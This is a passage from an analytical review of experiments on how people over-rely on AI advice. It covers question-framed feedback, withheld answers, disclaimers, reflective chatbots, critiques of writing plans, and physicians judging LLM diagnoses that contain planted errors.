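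An earlier experiment suggests that the form of the advice may matter more than a pause before it. In 2022, *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reported on 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts who decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in mental health crises. Their decisions showed no bias without an AI, but when a biased AI told them what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

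When the same kind of biased system only attached a descriptive flag to the case, without recommending a response, participants' decisions remained unbiased. They did not have to wait, commit to an answer or write anything down. The flag still reflected the AI's biased assessment, but participants had to decide for themselves what it meant for the person in the case.

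## AI advice that gives hints or questions instead of an answer

The flag in the emergency experiment gave participants information and left the decision to them. Other designs go further and withhold the AI's conclusion. The AI asks a question or gives an argument without its last step, and users have to finish the reasoning themselves. They can't accept an answer they haven't seen, which should protect them when the AI is wrong, but they also lose a helpful answer when it is right.

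### An explanation phrased as a question

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) presented question-framed feedback as a new idea. The researchers asked 204 participants to judge whether socially divisive statements were logically valid, meaning that the conclusion followed from the reason given. They compared no feedback, an AI's assessment with an explanation, and the same kind of explanation turned into a question. *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (Tian, Amin and Yin, 2026) describes the question as asking whether the conclusion would follow if the reason were true.

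In an invented example, a reader sees the statement "A tourist robbed my neighbour, so tourists make this town dangerous." An AI that explains would tell her that the argument fails because one robbery is little evidence about tourists in general. An AI that uses questions would instead ask her, "If one tourist robbed somebody, does it follow that tourists make the town dangerous?"

People recognised flawed statements significantly more often with questions than with explanations or with no feedback. This is surprising because the AI was always correct, so anyone who accepted all its stated assessments would have made no mistakes. People must have rejected or overlooked some of them. This may be partly because the topics were divisive. People often have strong views on such issues and may resist being told that an argument for their side is bad more than they resist a question that lets them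 judge it themselves.

MIT Media Lab's project page *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, which reports 210 participants, adds that questions increased people's desire to check information against other sources. It too describes an improvement on logically invalid statements, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from participants being more suspicious. Being asked "does it follow?" is a fairly strong hint that it doesn't, and someone who took the hint every time would catch more bad arguments but also reject more good ones.

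A study in which the AI never makes mistakes also cannot show how its questions affect overreliance. The AI does much of the critical thinking by picking the step in the argument that deserves a second look. With the tourist statement, it has already found the weak point, and the reader only has to agree. Danry and colleagues' participants were much like the algebra students whose teacher knew which worked examples were wrong. If the AI had asked about a sound step and passed over a faulty one, its question might have drawn their attention away from the error.

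### A disclaimer, highlighted words and a missing answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested withholding the answer of an AI that was often wrong. They recruited 400 paid participants through the website Prolific. Each participant answered two hard, five-option logic questions from the US law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two glass jars, one holding 403 chickpeas and the other 856 jelly beans. Participants first answered alone, then read advice from GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and answered again.

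The researchers controlled the quality of the advice. Half of the logic recommendations were wrong, and the advice on the jars ranged from far too low to far too high. GPT-4o's ability therefore hardly matters to the result, which is about how people treated a mix of good and bad advice.

About 100 people saw each of four versions of the advice. The plain version recommended an answer and explained it. A second version added a sentence reminding people to verify the information and adapt it to their problem. A third highlighted words to which the model had assigned a low probability when generating them, using red for those below about 37% and pink for those below about 61%. The last version left the answer implicit. On the logic questions, it gave reasons for one option without stating it, and on the jars it gave every step of the calculation except the final one. For example, it might estimate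 that a jar held 12 layers of 40 chickpeas and leave the multiplication to the reader.

Bo and colleagues measured reliance by adapting the two ratios of the appropriateness view, which count only disagreements. Relative LLM reliance is the share of useful advice that people followed, and relative self-reliance is the share of useless advice that they resisted. They also calculated an appropriate reliance ratio by dividing the share of useful advice followed by the share of useless advice followed. A ratio of 1 means that people follow both kinds equally often.

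Advice counts as useless if following it would not have improved the person's answer, even if that answer was also wrong. By this measure, someone who switches from one wrong option to another is over-relying, although her answer is no worse. Bo and colleagues defend this by arguing that she would have done better to keep working on the question herself.

People can move their estimates part of the way towards the advice, so the researchers also had to decide how large a move counts as following it. In the jar figures below, following the advice means moving more than half the distance towards it.

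| Version of the advice | Logic: useful advice followed | Logic: useless advice resisted | Logic: ratio | Jars: useful advice followed | Jars: useless advice resisted | Jars: ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 1.17 | 80% | 39% | 1.32 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 | 74% | 47% | 1.38 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% | 1.35 | 80% | 42% | 1.37 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 | 45% | 55% | 1.01 |

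On the logic questions, people resisted useless advice significantly more often when the answer was implicit or when highlighting marked the doubtful words. They also followed useful advice less often, by 8 percentage points with the implicit answer and 14 with highlighting. Neither drop was statistically significant on its own, but Bo and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as people relying less on the AI in general, which seems right. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio.

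There is only thin evidence that a fixed one-sentence disclaimer works better than anything more elaborate. The improvement was significant at p = 0.04, but Bo and colleagues made 36 such comparisons across the two tasks, so one or two would probably have come out significant by chance. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars under any definition of following the advice. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may stop noticing a disclaimer that never changes.

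The ratio can rise considerably even when people barely get better at telling useful advice from useless advice. When Bo and colleagues counted only near-complete adoption of the advice on the jars, the disclaimer raised the ratio from 1.45 to 1.91, but the gap between the shares of useful and useless advice that people followed grew only from 15 to 18 percentage points.

The implicit answer did worst on the jars. People moved more than halfway towards the advice 45% of the time whether or not it was useful, so their discrimination fell from 19 points to zero. Bo and colleagues suggest that some people were content with their own estimate or thought the sum was not worth doing. That fits the cost-benefit account, since the total bonus for all the questions was at most 26 cents and averaged 7. Yet people spent nearly twice as long on the implicit advice as on the plain version, relative to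 the time they took over their first answer.

None of the versions significantly changed accuracy in either task. Across all four, people got 36% of the logic questions right alone and 46% with advice. They would have done slightly better by copying the AI every time, and would have reached 62% if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the AI had it. Their estimates for the jars were off by an average of 46% before the advice and 47% after it.

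People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had decided well. On the logic questions, confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the AI than after a right one. Among the individual versions, this difference was significant only for highlighting, which was meant to show where the AI was unsure. With the disclaimer, though, people who followed bad advice gained less confidence than people who followed good advice. On the jars, only the implicit answer led to significantly larger gains in confidence after right decisions than after wrong ones.

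Since everyone had already answered alone, a disclaimer or a missing answer might do more for users who go straight to the AI.

### One chatbot that advises and one that asks

*How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), describes a much larger trial, in which people could talk to the chatbot. BIT studies how people make decisions and advises organisations on it. In August 2025, it gave adults in the UK and US a series of scenarios, each designed to bring out a known bias. It analysed responses from 3,793 people, after removing the fastest 5% in each group.

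One group had no chatbot. The others had "Pip", a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that already had the on-screen question as context. The optional group could choose whether to use it, while the advice and reflective groups had to. Instructions allowed the advice group's chatbot to help fully and give its best guess. The reflective group's chatbot had instructions not to give solutions. It could explain common decision traps, but had to respond with open-ended questions, such as what users were assuming or what they knew from experience.

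BIT describes the compulsory chat in two ways. It writes in its summary that people saw the AI's advice by default, but in its description of the method that they had to send at least one message before they could answer. In the appendix, it attributes the number of people who left to "forcing participants to engage with AI", which fits the second description. So the trial combined a required conversation with a particular kind of reply, and only the comparison between the advice group and the reflective group isolates the effect of the reply.

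BIT measured each bias by showing half of every group one version of a scenario and the other half another. The versions differed in a detail that should not have affected the choice, and the size of the bias is the difference between the two halves' choices. Bold figures differ significantly from those of the group without a chatbot. Most of them are approximate because they come from adding up coefficients in the appendix.

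| Scenario | No chatbot | Optional chat | Advice | Reflective questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk cost | 29 points | 23 points | **16 points** | 24 points |
| Outcome bias | 32 points | 26 points | **10 points** | 25 points |
| Anchoring (births per day) | 24,000 | **10,000** | **2,000** | 20,000 |
| Decoy | 10 points | **18 points** | **30 points** | 17 points |
| Trolley problem | 71 points | 66 points | 67 points | **56 points** |

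In the sunk-cost scenario, people imagined that they had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and that the local library then offered a better room for free. Half imagined having already paid the full $300, and the rest only a $30 deposit, with $270 still to pay. Neither payment was refundable. The library was the better choice either way, but without a chatbot, 52% stayed with the hotel after paying in full, compared with 23% after paying the deposit. The chatbot's advice reduced these shares to 32% and 16%.

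Users of the reflective chatbot stayed with the hotel 53% of the time after paying in full and 30% after paying the deposit. The gap between these figures, which measures bias, was slightly smaller than the gap without a chatbot, but only because decisions got worse in the deposit version, where significantly more people chose the worse room.

Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out. In the experiment, people imagined driving a taxi passenger to the airport by a route that makes 11% of drivers late, when the alternative makes 15% late. Half read that the passenger caught the flight, and half read that a truck delayed them and the passenger missed it. They then chose a route for the next trip. Reading about the missed flight raised the share who switched to the worse route by 32 percentage points, although one missed flight is a poor reason to switch. Advice cut this increase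 to 10 points, while the reflective chatbot had no significant effect.

The outcomes of this scenario seem to be mislabelled in the appendix, because the printed coefficients would mean that missing a flight made people more likely to choose the same route again. If the labels for the two journeys were swapped, then after a missed flight 65% chose the worse route without a chatbot, 66% with reflective questions and 31% with advice. The other possible correction would mean that the advice led most people to choose the less reliable route, which is hard to believe.

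The largest difference came from a question about how many babies are born in the US each day. Before estimating, people said whether the answer was above or below either 100 or 50,000, a number they were told had been picked at random. Without a chatbot, the median estimate was about 24,000 higher among people shown 50,000 than among those shown 100. This gap was about 2,000 when the chatbot gave advice (the appendix implies nearer 800) and about 20,000 when it asked reflective questions.

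The right answer is about 9,900 births a day in America. Someone who doesn't know this can learn it from a chatbot that gives its best guess, but a question about her assumptions might at best lead her to estimate it from the population and the average lifespan. The advice removed most of the anchoring by supplying a fact, so this result shows very little about how well people were thinking.

That explanation does not cover the club meeting, where everything people needed was on the screen. The more likely problem there is that the questions were too general. The instructions suggested asking the user which part of the problem felt most important. Someone who hates the idea of wasting the club's $300 can answer that sincerely and end up more attached to the hotel. A question like those Danry and colleagues used would have focused on the weak step in the reasoning: does the money being gone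 mean that the hotel is the better place to meet?

### Where advice made things worse

The decoy scenario had the opposite result. People chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and a more expensive one for print and online together. Half of them also saw a print-only subscription at the same price as the combined one, which nobody should want. In earlier research, a decoy like this made the combined offer look like good value and drew people to it. Here, among people without a chatbot, the decoy did not have that effect, although it did lead fewer of them to choose the cheap option.

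Advice roughly tripled that drop, from 10 points to 30. BIT's own tests of the chatbot may explain why. Without the decoy, the chatbot could treat the higher price as a trick to influence buyers, which BIT considers a mistake, and steer them to the cheap subscription. When the decoy was listed, the chatbot could correctly identify it and then recommend the combined offer as the most logical choice, which is the choice a decoy is meant to encourage. A stronger model might avoid this, but users could not easily notice the problem because each saw only one version of the question, and the advice for that version sounded sensible.

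With the reflective chatbot, the drop was 17 points, and the difference from the group without a chatbot was not significant at the 5% level. Withholding the answer seems to have protected people from some bad advice here.

The reflective chatbot's one significant success involved moral judgement. In one dilemma, someone can switch a runaway train onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. In the other, someone can save five people only by shoving a large man onto the track. Without a chatbot, about 85% of people approved of switching and 14% of shoving. With reflective questions, about 83% approved of switching and 27% of shoving. BIT suggests that the questions led people to consider how similar the cases are and so answer more consistently.

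This reading has two problems. First, the appendix groups people by which dilemma they saw first and counts one answer per person, probably the first. If so, those who judged Frank had not yet read about Denise and could not have been comparing the two. Second, consistency is not always an improvement. BIT points out that Kantian ethics treats the cases differently, because Frank would be using a man as a means to save the others. Someone who comes to approve of both actions may have thought more carefully, or may have been talked out of a sound distinction.

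BIT then took the chatbot away and gave everyone two new scenarios. One was a decoy problem about gym classes. In the other, people said how likely they were to see a film with terrible reviews, either with a ticket they had already paid for or before buying one. The groups did not differ significantly in either bias. BIT had designed the reflective chatbot partly because of worries that relying on AI weakens people's thinking, but this test showed no such harm from the advice and no benefit from the questions. Either effect would have had to appear within minutes, after a single earlier scenario of the same kind, so this was a demanding test for a lasting effect.

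### The people who left

Many people never reached the end of the trial, and how many depended on the group.

| Group | Started | Finished | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No chatbot | 1,301 | 94% | 5 min 59 s |
| Optional chat | 1,285 | 83% | 7 min 20 s |
| Advice | 1,301 | 70% | 9 min 49 s |
| Reflective questions | 1,221 | 65% | 9 min 48 s |

Random assignment makes groups alike at the start. If the chatbot makes some kinds of people more likely to quit, the remaining groups may differ for reasons unrelated to what it said. BIT found that the people who finished were younger on average, less likely to have a job and more likely to have an above-median income than those who left. Half of the finishers in the reflective group had used a large language model before, compared with 42% of those in the group without a chatbot.

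Suppose that 65 of every 100 people are patient and make the wrong choice 20% of the time, while the other 35 are impatient and make the wrong choice 50% of the time. In a group with no chatbot, six impatient people leave, and the 94 who finish are wrong about 29% of the time. In a group with a slow chatbot, all 35 impatient people leave, and those who finish are wrong 20% of the time. The chatbot appears to have prevented about nine errors per 100 people, but the difference comes entirely from more impatient people leaving.

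The bias could also run the other way, if careful people were the ones who objected to a compulsory chat. BIT therefore calculated the worst case, using a method from the economist David Lee. The method discards people from the groups that lost fewer participants, choosing those whose answers did most to produce the result. To match the reflective group, BIT had to discard about 31% of the finishers who had no chatbot. In this worst case, some results in every scenario could shrink substantially or even reverse.

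That is a severe test, and real dropout is unlikely to follow such an unfavorable pattern. Dropout is also less likely to bias the comparison between advice and reflective questions than the comparison of either group with no chatbot. The two chatbot groups took the same time and lost similar shares of people (30% and 35%), so the kind of people who leave when a chatbot is slow probably left both. In the taxi scenario, these groups differed by about 35 points among people who read about the missed flight, and only a very unusual pattern of dropout would produce a gap that large.

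### The cost of withholding a right answer

Bo and colleagues' figures allow a rough calculation of when a missing answer is worth it. Let q be the share of disagreements in which following the AI would improve the person's answer. Withholding the answer lowers the share of useful advice she follows by some amount L, and lowers the share of useless advice she follows by G. It leads to more good decisions about whether to follow the AI when

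q < G / (G + L)

On the logic questions, G was 19 points and L was 8, so the implicit answer helps as long as the AI's answer would be an improvement in fewer than about 70% of disagreements. On the jar problems, G was 16 and L was 35, which lowers the limit to about 31%. These limits are imprecise, because each rests on about 100 people answering two questions per task, but the difference between them is large. Readers lose little when an argument omits its last line if they can see where it leads, but many won't bother to work it out if that takes arithmetic.

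The share q differs from the AI's overall accuracy and depends on the user. An AI might be right on 90% of two-option questions and make its mistakes independently of the user's. A novice who is right 60% of the time would then disagree with it on 42 questions in 100, and the AI would be right on 36 of those, or 86%. An expert who is also right 90% of the time would disagree with it on 18, and the AI would be right on nine, or 50%. With the limit at 70%, withholding the answer would help the expert and harm the novice. That limit came from people who found the questions very hard, so the limit for experts could be quite different.

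BIT's trial shows that reflective questions can lead to worse choices than advice when q is high. In the two scenarios with a clearly better option, the chatbot could recommend that option almost every time. With reflective questions instead of advice, about 21 more people in every 100 chose the worse room in the scenario where they had paid for the hotel in full, and about 35 more chose the worse route in the missed-flight scenario. These are large increases for decisions that required no expertise. They would be harder to see in an experiment like Bo and colleagues', where half of the logic recommendations were wrong by design.

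Advice that withholds the answer can also mislead people when the underlying recommendation is wrong. The implicit version of a bad recommendation still contained arguments for the wrong option, and people followed useless advice of this kind 37% of the times they could have. Tutoring systems have a separate reason to give hints, since students will later have to work without the tutor, but that reason doesn't apply to someone who only wants to book the right room.

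### Questions about the user's own reasons

Tian and colleagues think that most of these designs ask the wrong questions. A question like Danry and colleagues' leads the user through reasoning the AI chose. She answers it without saying why she held her own view, so a mistake in her reasons can go uncorrected.

Their alternative, AI-Assisted Critical Thinking, starts from the user's argument. They tested it on people estimating house prices, using a chat interface connected to a model trained for that task. The person gives a decision and the reasons for it. The system calculates how the conclusion would change if parts of the argument were different, and uses this to look for three kinds of flaw: relevant information missing from the argument, unreliable reasons, and conflicting reasons. It asks the person about the flaws it finds, and can suggest a correction or show patterns from the model's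 training data.

For example, someone might value a house highly because it has four bedrooms and a new kitchen. The system could ask whether she would still do so given that the house is very small for its number of bedrooms. That question gives her information about this particular house, which BIT's general prompts could not do, and addresses something missing from the reasons she gave.

In a controlled study with participants from Prolific, Tian and colleagues compared this system with ordinary explained advice and with a design that shows evidence for and against several answers without recommending one. Their system reduced overreliance more, but it was also more mentally demanding, and they report that it may have increased underreliance. Bo and colleagues found the same tradeoff with much simpler changes to the advice, so a detailed critique of the user's own argument does not clearly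 avoid it.

Overreliance fell mostly among people who knew more about the subject, were very familiar with AI or had more education. Deliberate reflection similarly helped residents but not students. Someone who knows little about houses cannot check the AI's criticism of her valuation, just as she cannot check its other advice.

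## Questioning an AI's plan for a piece of writing

Most of the tasks discussed so far had a right answer or a clearly better option, so researchers could count how often people followed wrong advice. Writing is harder to study because a text can be good in many ways, and whether a choice is a mistake depends on what the text is for. Leaving out opposing evidence is normal in a persuasive essay, but it would mislead a product team that wants to know what its customers think. To study overreliance in writing, researchers have therefore measured how far an AI's output shapes what people produce, or planted a flaw in the output and counted the people who missed it.

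### Measuring how closely people follow a suggestion

Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, took the first approach. They had 47 people read an O. Henry short story in which a man waits for an old friend, who turns out to be a policeman. Each person then did two writing tasks, one with an AI suggestion on the screen. In the analytical task, they judged whether the man had been wise to wait, and the suggestion was a complete answer. In the creative task, they rewrote the ending from the policeman's point of view, and the suggestion was only an outline.

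People who write about the same story will use many of the same words anyway. To allow for this, Welzel and Vincent also compared the suggestion with texts by people who had not seen it. Their simplest measure was

word overlap = number of different words found in both texts ÷ number of different words found in either text

Average word overlap was 0.093 for people who had not seen the suggestion and 0.108 for those who had. If each text contained 100 different words, this would be a rise from 17 shared words to 19 or 20. Similarity in grammatical structure and sentiment (whether sentences were positive, negative or neutral) also rose significantly, but similarity in meaning did not.

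The effect came mainly from the analytical task. In the creative task, only similarity in sentiment rose significantly. Outlines may leave writers freer than complete answers do, but the task and the type of suggestion changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

A small rise in word overlap can also understate a suggestion's influence, because a person can adopt an argument and put it in her own words. After the task with a suggestion, 28 of the 47 people said they would have written something different without it, and 15 of the 47 mentioned different ideas or content.

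Welzel and Vincent call what they measured "adoption" rather than overreliance. They checked the suggestions for accuracy beforehand and did not grade the finished texts, so a participant whose text resembled the suggestion may have recognised a good idea. Similarity can show that an AI influenced a text, but not that the writer should have rejected the suggestion.

They also built an editor that shows writers, as they type, how closely their draft matches any AI text they have pasted into a side panel. Four students tried it while thinking aloud, with no comparison group. One tried to lower the similarity bars, while another looked at them and decided there was room to rely on the AI more. Nobody has yet tested whether the editor improves people's writing or judgement.

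### A plan with a flaw in it

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) took the second approach. Many AI tools now list the steps they will follow before they produce a long piece of work. In principle, a user can check this plan to see whether the AI has misunderstood her, which is easier than checking every sentence of the result. But she can also accept a sensible-looking plan without thinking about it.

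In the experiment, 214 people in the UK and US reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks. GPT-4o had written the plans and drafts in advance, so everyone saw the same ones. Three of the plans contained a deliberate flaw, which carried over into the draft.

| Writing task | Flaw in the plan |
| --- | --- |
| Notice about library improvements | None |
| Report on user reviews of a productivity app | One step emphasises praise, although many reviews are complaints |
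| Persuasive essay in favour of importing prescription drugs | None |
| Summary of a city council meeting for the mayor | No step covers follow-up actions, which the task asked for |
| Short summary of a news article | Some steps are irrelevant |

Participants read the plan and draft and rated how ready both were to use. Then they answered their group's questions, rated readiness again and wrote feedback for the AI.

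In the assumptions group, participants opened at least one step of the plan and answered a question such as "What assumptions underlie plan step 5". They could tick either of two suggested assumptions or write their own. In the what-if group, they picked the most critical step and answered "What happens if this step fails or changes?" in their own words. A third group answered both sets of questions, and a control group just clicked a button to proceed.

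Ghosh and colleagues counted accepting a flawed plan or draft as overreliance and rejecting a sound one as underreliance. They counted feedback as accurate if it identified the planted flaw or correctly found nothing wrong. They coded the feedback by hand but do not report who coded it or whether the coders knew which questions each participant had answered.

This scoring depends on the researchers' list of flaws being complete, and it probably wasn't. For instance, the draft about the council meeting states that the motion passed unanimously, but the minutes record only that it carried. A participant who objected to that claim but overlooked the missing follow-up actions would have been scored as inaccurate despite finding a real error.

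People were also encouraged to find fault, because they were asked for the feedback "needed to improve" the plan or draft and could earn a bonus for good feedback. This applied to every group, so it should not favour one set of questions over another, but people may be less critical of a draft when they aren't paid to review it.

### Which questions worked

The assumptions questions had the best results on most measures, but few of the differences were statistically significant.

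| Measure | Order of the groups | Significant differences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overreliance | Lowest with assumptions, highest with what-if | Assumptions lower than what-if |
| Underreliance | Lowest with assumptions, highest in the control group | None |
| Accurate feedback | Most with assumptions, then both, control and what-if | Assumptions higher than what-if |
| Changed readiness rating | Most with assumptions, then both, what-if and control | Assumptions higher than what-if and control |

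The effect size reported for overreliance implies a gap of at most about 20 percentage points between the assumptions and what-if groups. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions questions most effectively reduced overreliance, but showing a reduction requires a comparison with the control group, which had no questions, and neither group differed significantly from it. The what-if questions may have increased overreliance, the assumptions questions may have reduced it, or both.

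Answering both sets of questions did not significantly improve any of these measures compared with the control group, but it also wasn't significantly worse than answering the assumptions questions alone. The experiment therefore gives no reason to combine the two sets, though it doesn't show that combining them does harm.

These tests also treat several answers from one person as if they came from different people, which makes differences look more certain than they are. Ghosh and colleagues therefore fitted a second model that allowed for repeated answers and for differences between participants. The result seems to reverse in this model, which estimated accuracy at 33% in the assumptions group, 42% in the group with both sets of questions, 52% in the control group and 58% in the what-if group.

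A likely explanation is that right and wrong judgements were swapped in the model. That would also explain why the model shows people doing better on the flawed plans than on the sound ones, when the raw results show the opposite. If so, the assumptions group was right about 67% of the time and the control group about 48%, a substantial benefit. But the paper does not mention a reversal. It also gives two p-values for the difference between these groups, 0.002 and 0.33, which are too far apart to be explained by the usual correction for multiple comparisons. Until someone checks the data, the experiment supports the assumptions questions over the what-if questions, but not clearly over no questions at all.

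Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the four groups in rotation, which is close to random. This should have produced groups of about equal size, but 60 people finished in the control group and only 45 in the assumptions group. They attributed the differences to dropout. As in BIT's chatbot trial, uneven dropout could have biased the comparison. The length of the questions probably didn't cause the dropout, because 59 people finished in the group that had to answer both sets.

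The evidence on trust is weaker. Ghosh and colleagues treat any change in a readiness rating, up or down, as a sign that someone has reconsidered how far to trust the AI. But someone who has judged a plan correctly has no reason to change her rating. The differences between groups were also no longer significant once the analysis accounted for repeated answers and individual differences.

### What participants thought of the questions

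The four groups did not differ significantly in how mentally demanding they found the work overall. People found the assumptions questions less demanding than the combined set, but not significantly less demanding than the what-if questions.

Participants rated the combined set of assumptions and what-if questions significantly more helpful than either set alone, although it had not measurably improved their feedback. Ghosh and colleagues also write that users found the what-if questions more helpful than the assumptions questions, but that difference was not significant. In separate interviews, 12 people tried each set and a version with no questions. Six preferred the assumptions questions and four the what-if questions. When asked which best supported critical thinking, seven chose the assumptions questions and five the what-if questions.

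The four groups in the main experiment did not differ significantly in how much critical thinking they reported. If Ghosh and colleagues had relied on these ratings, they would have found no difference between the assumptions questions and the what-if questions, even though people who answered the assumptions questions were better at spotting flaws.

Participants' descriptions of their thinking also raise doubts about why the assumptions questions did better. Ghosh and colleagues designed the assumptions questions to encourage argument analysis (examining the premises behind a conclusion) and the what-if questions to encourage hypothesis testing. Two of the researchers coded a sample of the descriptions to agree on the categories, and one of them then coded the rest. Again, the paper does not report whether they knew which group each participant was in. Signs of hypothesis testing were most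 common in the assumptions group, and signs of argument analysis were most common in the what-if group. This difference could be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that each set of questions trained the skill it was meant to encourage.

### Short critiques beside each suggestion

A tool can also do some of the questioning. In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested one- or two-sentence critiques shown beside an AI's suggestions. The task was to shortlist charities for a grant or films for a family evening, rather than to write. The AI suggested criteria, such as a charity's past performance, and the critique pointed out a weakness, such as a new charity having had no time to build a record.

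The study had 24 participants, 12 with critiques and 12 without. Drosos and colleagues balanced the groups for experience with AI and spreadsheets, but do not say that they assigned people at random. There was no correct shortlist, so they measured how similar people's lists were. They were concerned that people who use generative AI tend to produce similar work, which they call "mechanised convergence". On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the median similarity between charity lists was 0.30 with critiques and 0.47 without. For film lists, it was 0.55 with critiques and 0.77 without.

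Neither difference was statistically significant. Even a real difference would be hard to interpret, because people can produce similar lists by copying the AI or by independently recognising the strongest candidates. More varied lists might come from more careful thought, or from critiques that made people doubt good criteria.

Scores on two questionnaires about reflective thinking were slightly lower with critiques, though again not significantly. People with critiques also agreed less that they had considered the AI might be wrong, averaging 3.08 out of 5 compared with 4.08 for people without them. Drosos and colleagues suggest that people may have relied too much on the critiques. Someone who sees the tool's output list its own weaknesses may feel that the checking has already been done. However, the difference in whether people had considered the AI might be wrong was one of four significant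 results among more than 30 questions, and one or two would be expected by chance.

The claim that critiques restore critical thinking rests mainly on what participants said as they worked. One participant, for example, realised they had assumed that a bigger grant would do proportionally more good. Two researchers drew up categories for these remarks and for on-screen actions, and one of them coded all 24 recordings. They report no blinding, which would have been difficult because participants with critiques often read them aloud. The number of reflective remarks did not differ significantly between the groups.

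Drosos and colleagues acknowledge that their interest in critical thinking could have biased them towards the critiques, and say they dropped many initial themes after looking for other interpretations. They also calculate that the study had slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting a large effect. The study therefore can't rule out a benefit, but its evidence for one is a set of examples chosen from the group that saw the critiques.

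### Why a narrow question might work better

The plan experiment offers some clues about why a narrow question might work better than a broad one, but it does not directly show that it does, because nobody received a general request to reflect. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that people can examine an assumption by looking at the step it belongs to, while a what-if question requires them to imagine a different plan and follow its consequences to the end.

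A what-if question may also lead people to take the flawed step for granted. In the report on the app, the flawed step was to emphasise praise. If that step failed, the report would contain less praise, which sounds like a loss. A participant could give that answer without asking whether the step belonged in the plan. If she instead asked what the step assumed, she might answer that most users are happy with the app. She could check this against the reviews, and would soon find complaints about syncing, reminders and the calendar.

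In the cost-benefit account, people check when the likely gain is worth the effort. A narrow question can raise the likely gain by making an error easier to find, and reduce the effort by giving people less to search. Someone told only to think carefully about the app report still has to search 971 words of reviews, six steps and a 521-word draft. One interviewee skimmed the draft and did not know where to start checking it. The questions about assumptions led this person back to a step that seemed to rely on information missing from the source. Asking people to consider the opposite may have reduced bias more than asking them to be fair because it also gave them something definite to do.

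But the questions may also have revealed part of the answer. For the faulty step in the app report, one of the two suggested assumptions was that a balanced view of positives and negatives is more persuasive, which is the approach the plan should have taken. GPT-4o wrote these options, and it also wrote the faulty plan, under instructions to include that kind of error. If a tool's plan contained an unintended error, the tool might not produce such a useful hint.

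Researchers could test this by giving three groups the same flawed plan. The first would get a question about the faulty step, the second a question about a sound step, and the third a general request to reflect. If only the first group did better, the benefit would depend on knowing which step to ask about.

Someone who asks good questions about each step of a plan can still overlook a missing step. The plan for the council summary left out the follow-up actions, and a participant could have examined the assumptions behind all six steps without noticing. To catch the omission, she would have had to reread the original request and look for anything the steps didn't cover.

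## Physicians who judge diagnoses from a language model

A diagnosis is easier to mark than a plan for a piece of writing, because researchers can use cases whose answers they know. They can also plant a mistake in an AI's diagnosis and see whether physicians correct it. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues did this in a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

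Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o on any case, or ignore it and use their usual reference sources. Half of the physicians got ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

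Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. The main score covered the diagnoses a participant considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
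| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

If these averages cover all six cases, they include three in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points on the other three.

Physicians did much worse when the advice was flawed, even after 20 hours of training. The training may still have helped, but every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show how much flawed advice would have lowered untrained physicians' performance. Like the Chicago programmes, the course was an educational strategy. It left physicians to notice when a recommendation needed checking, and nothing on the screen distinguished flawed recommendations from sound ones.

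The trial also had no group without AI, which makes the 14-point drop harder to interpret. Suppose a physician would score 75% on a case alone, 85% with right advice and 57% with wrong advice. Of the 28-point gap between right and wrong advice, 18 points would be harm from the error and 10 would be help she didn't get. Even a physician who recognized every error would do worse on those cases than a colleague who got right advice from ChatGPT. Qazi and colleagues attribute the whole drop to automation bias, but some of it may be this loss of help.

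Medical students in the United States also improved on average with AI after a lecture on its limits, but some got worse. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) had 185 second-year students rank the possible diagnoses in a case, consult a chatbot and rank them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did, and Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not reliably tell helpful influence from harmful. The ratings are weak evidence for that, because a student whom the AI had misled could truthfully call it influential. Still, 26 students switched to a less accurate ranking even though they had first written down their own.

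### A traffic light on each recommendation

In their next trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues in Pakistan randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to two groups. Both groups diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a red, orange or green light.

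According to the trial's registration, reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the researchers planned to ask three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1, to rate their confidence in the recommendation, and to set the light's colour from the average. The light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange otherwise.

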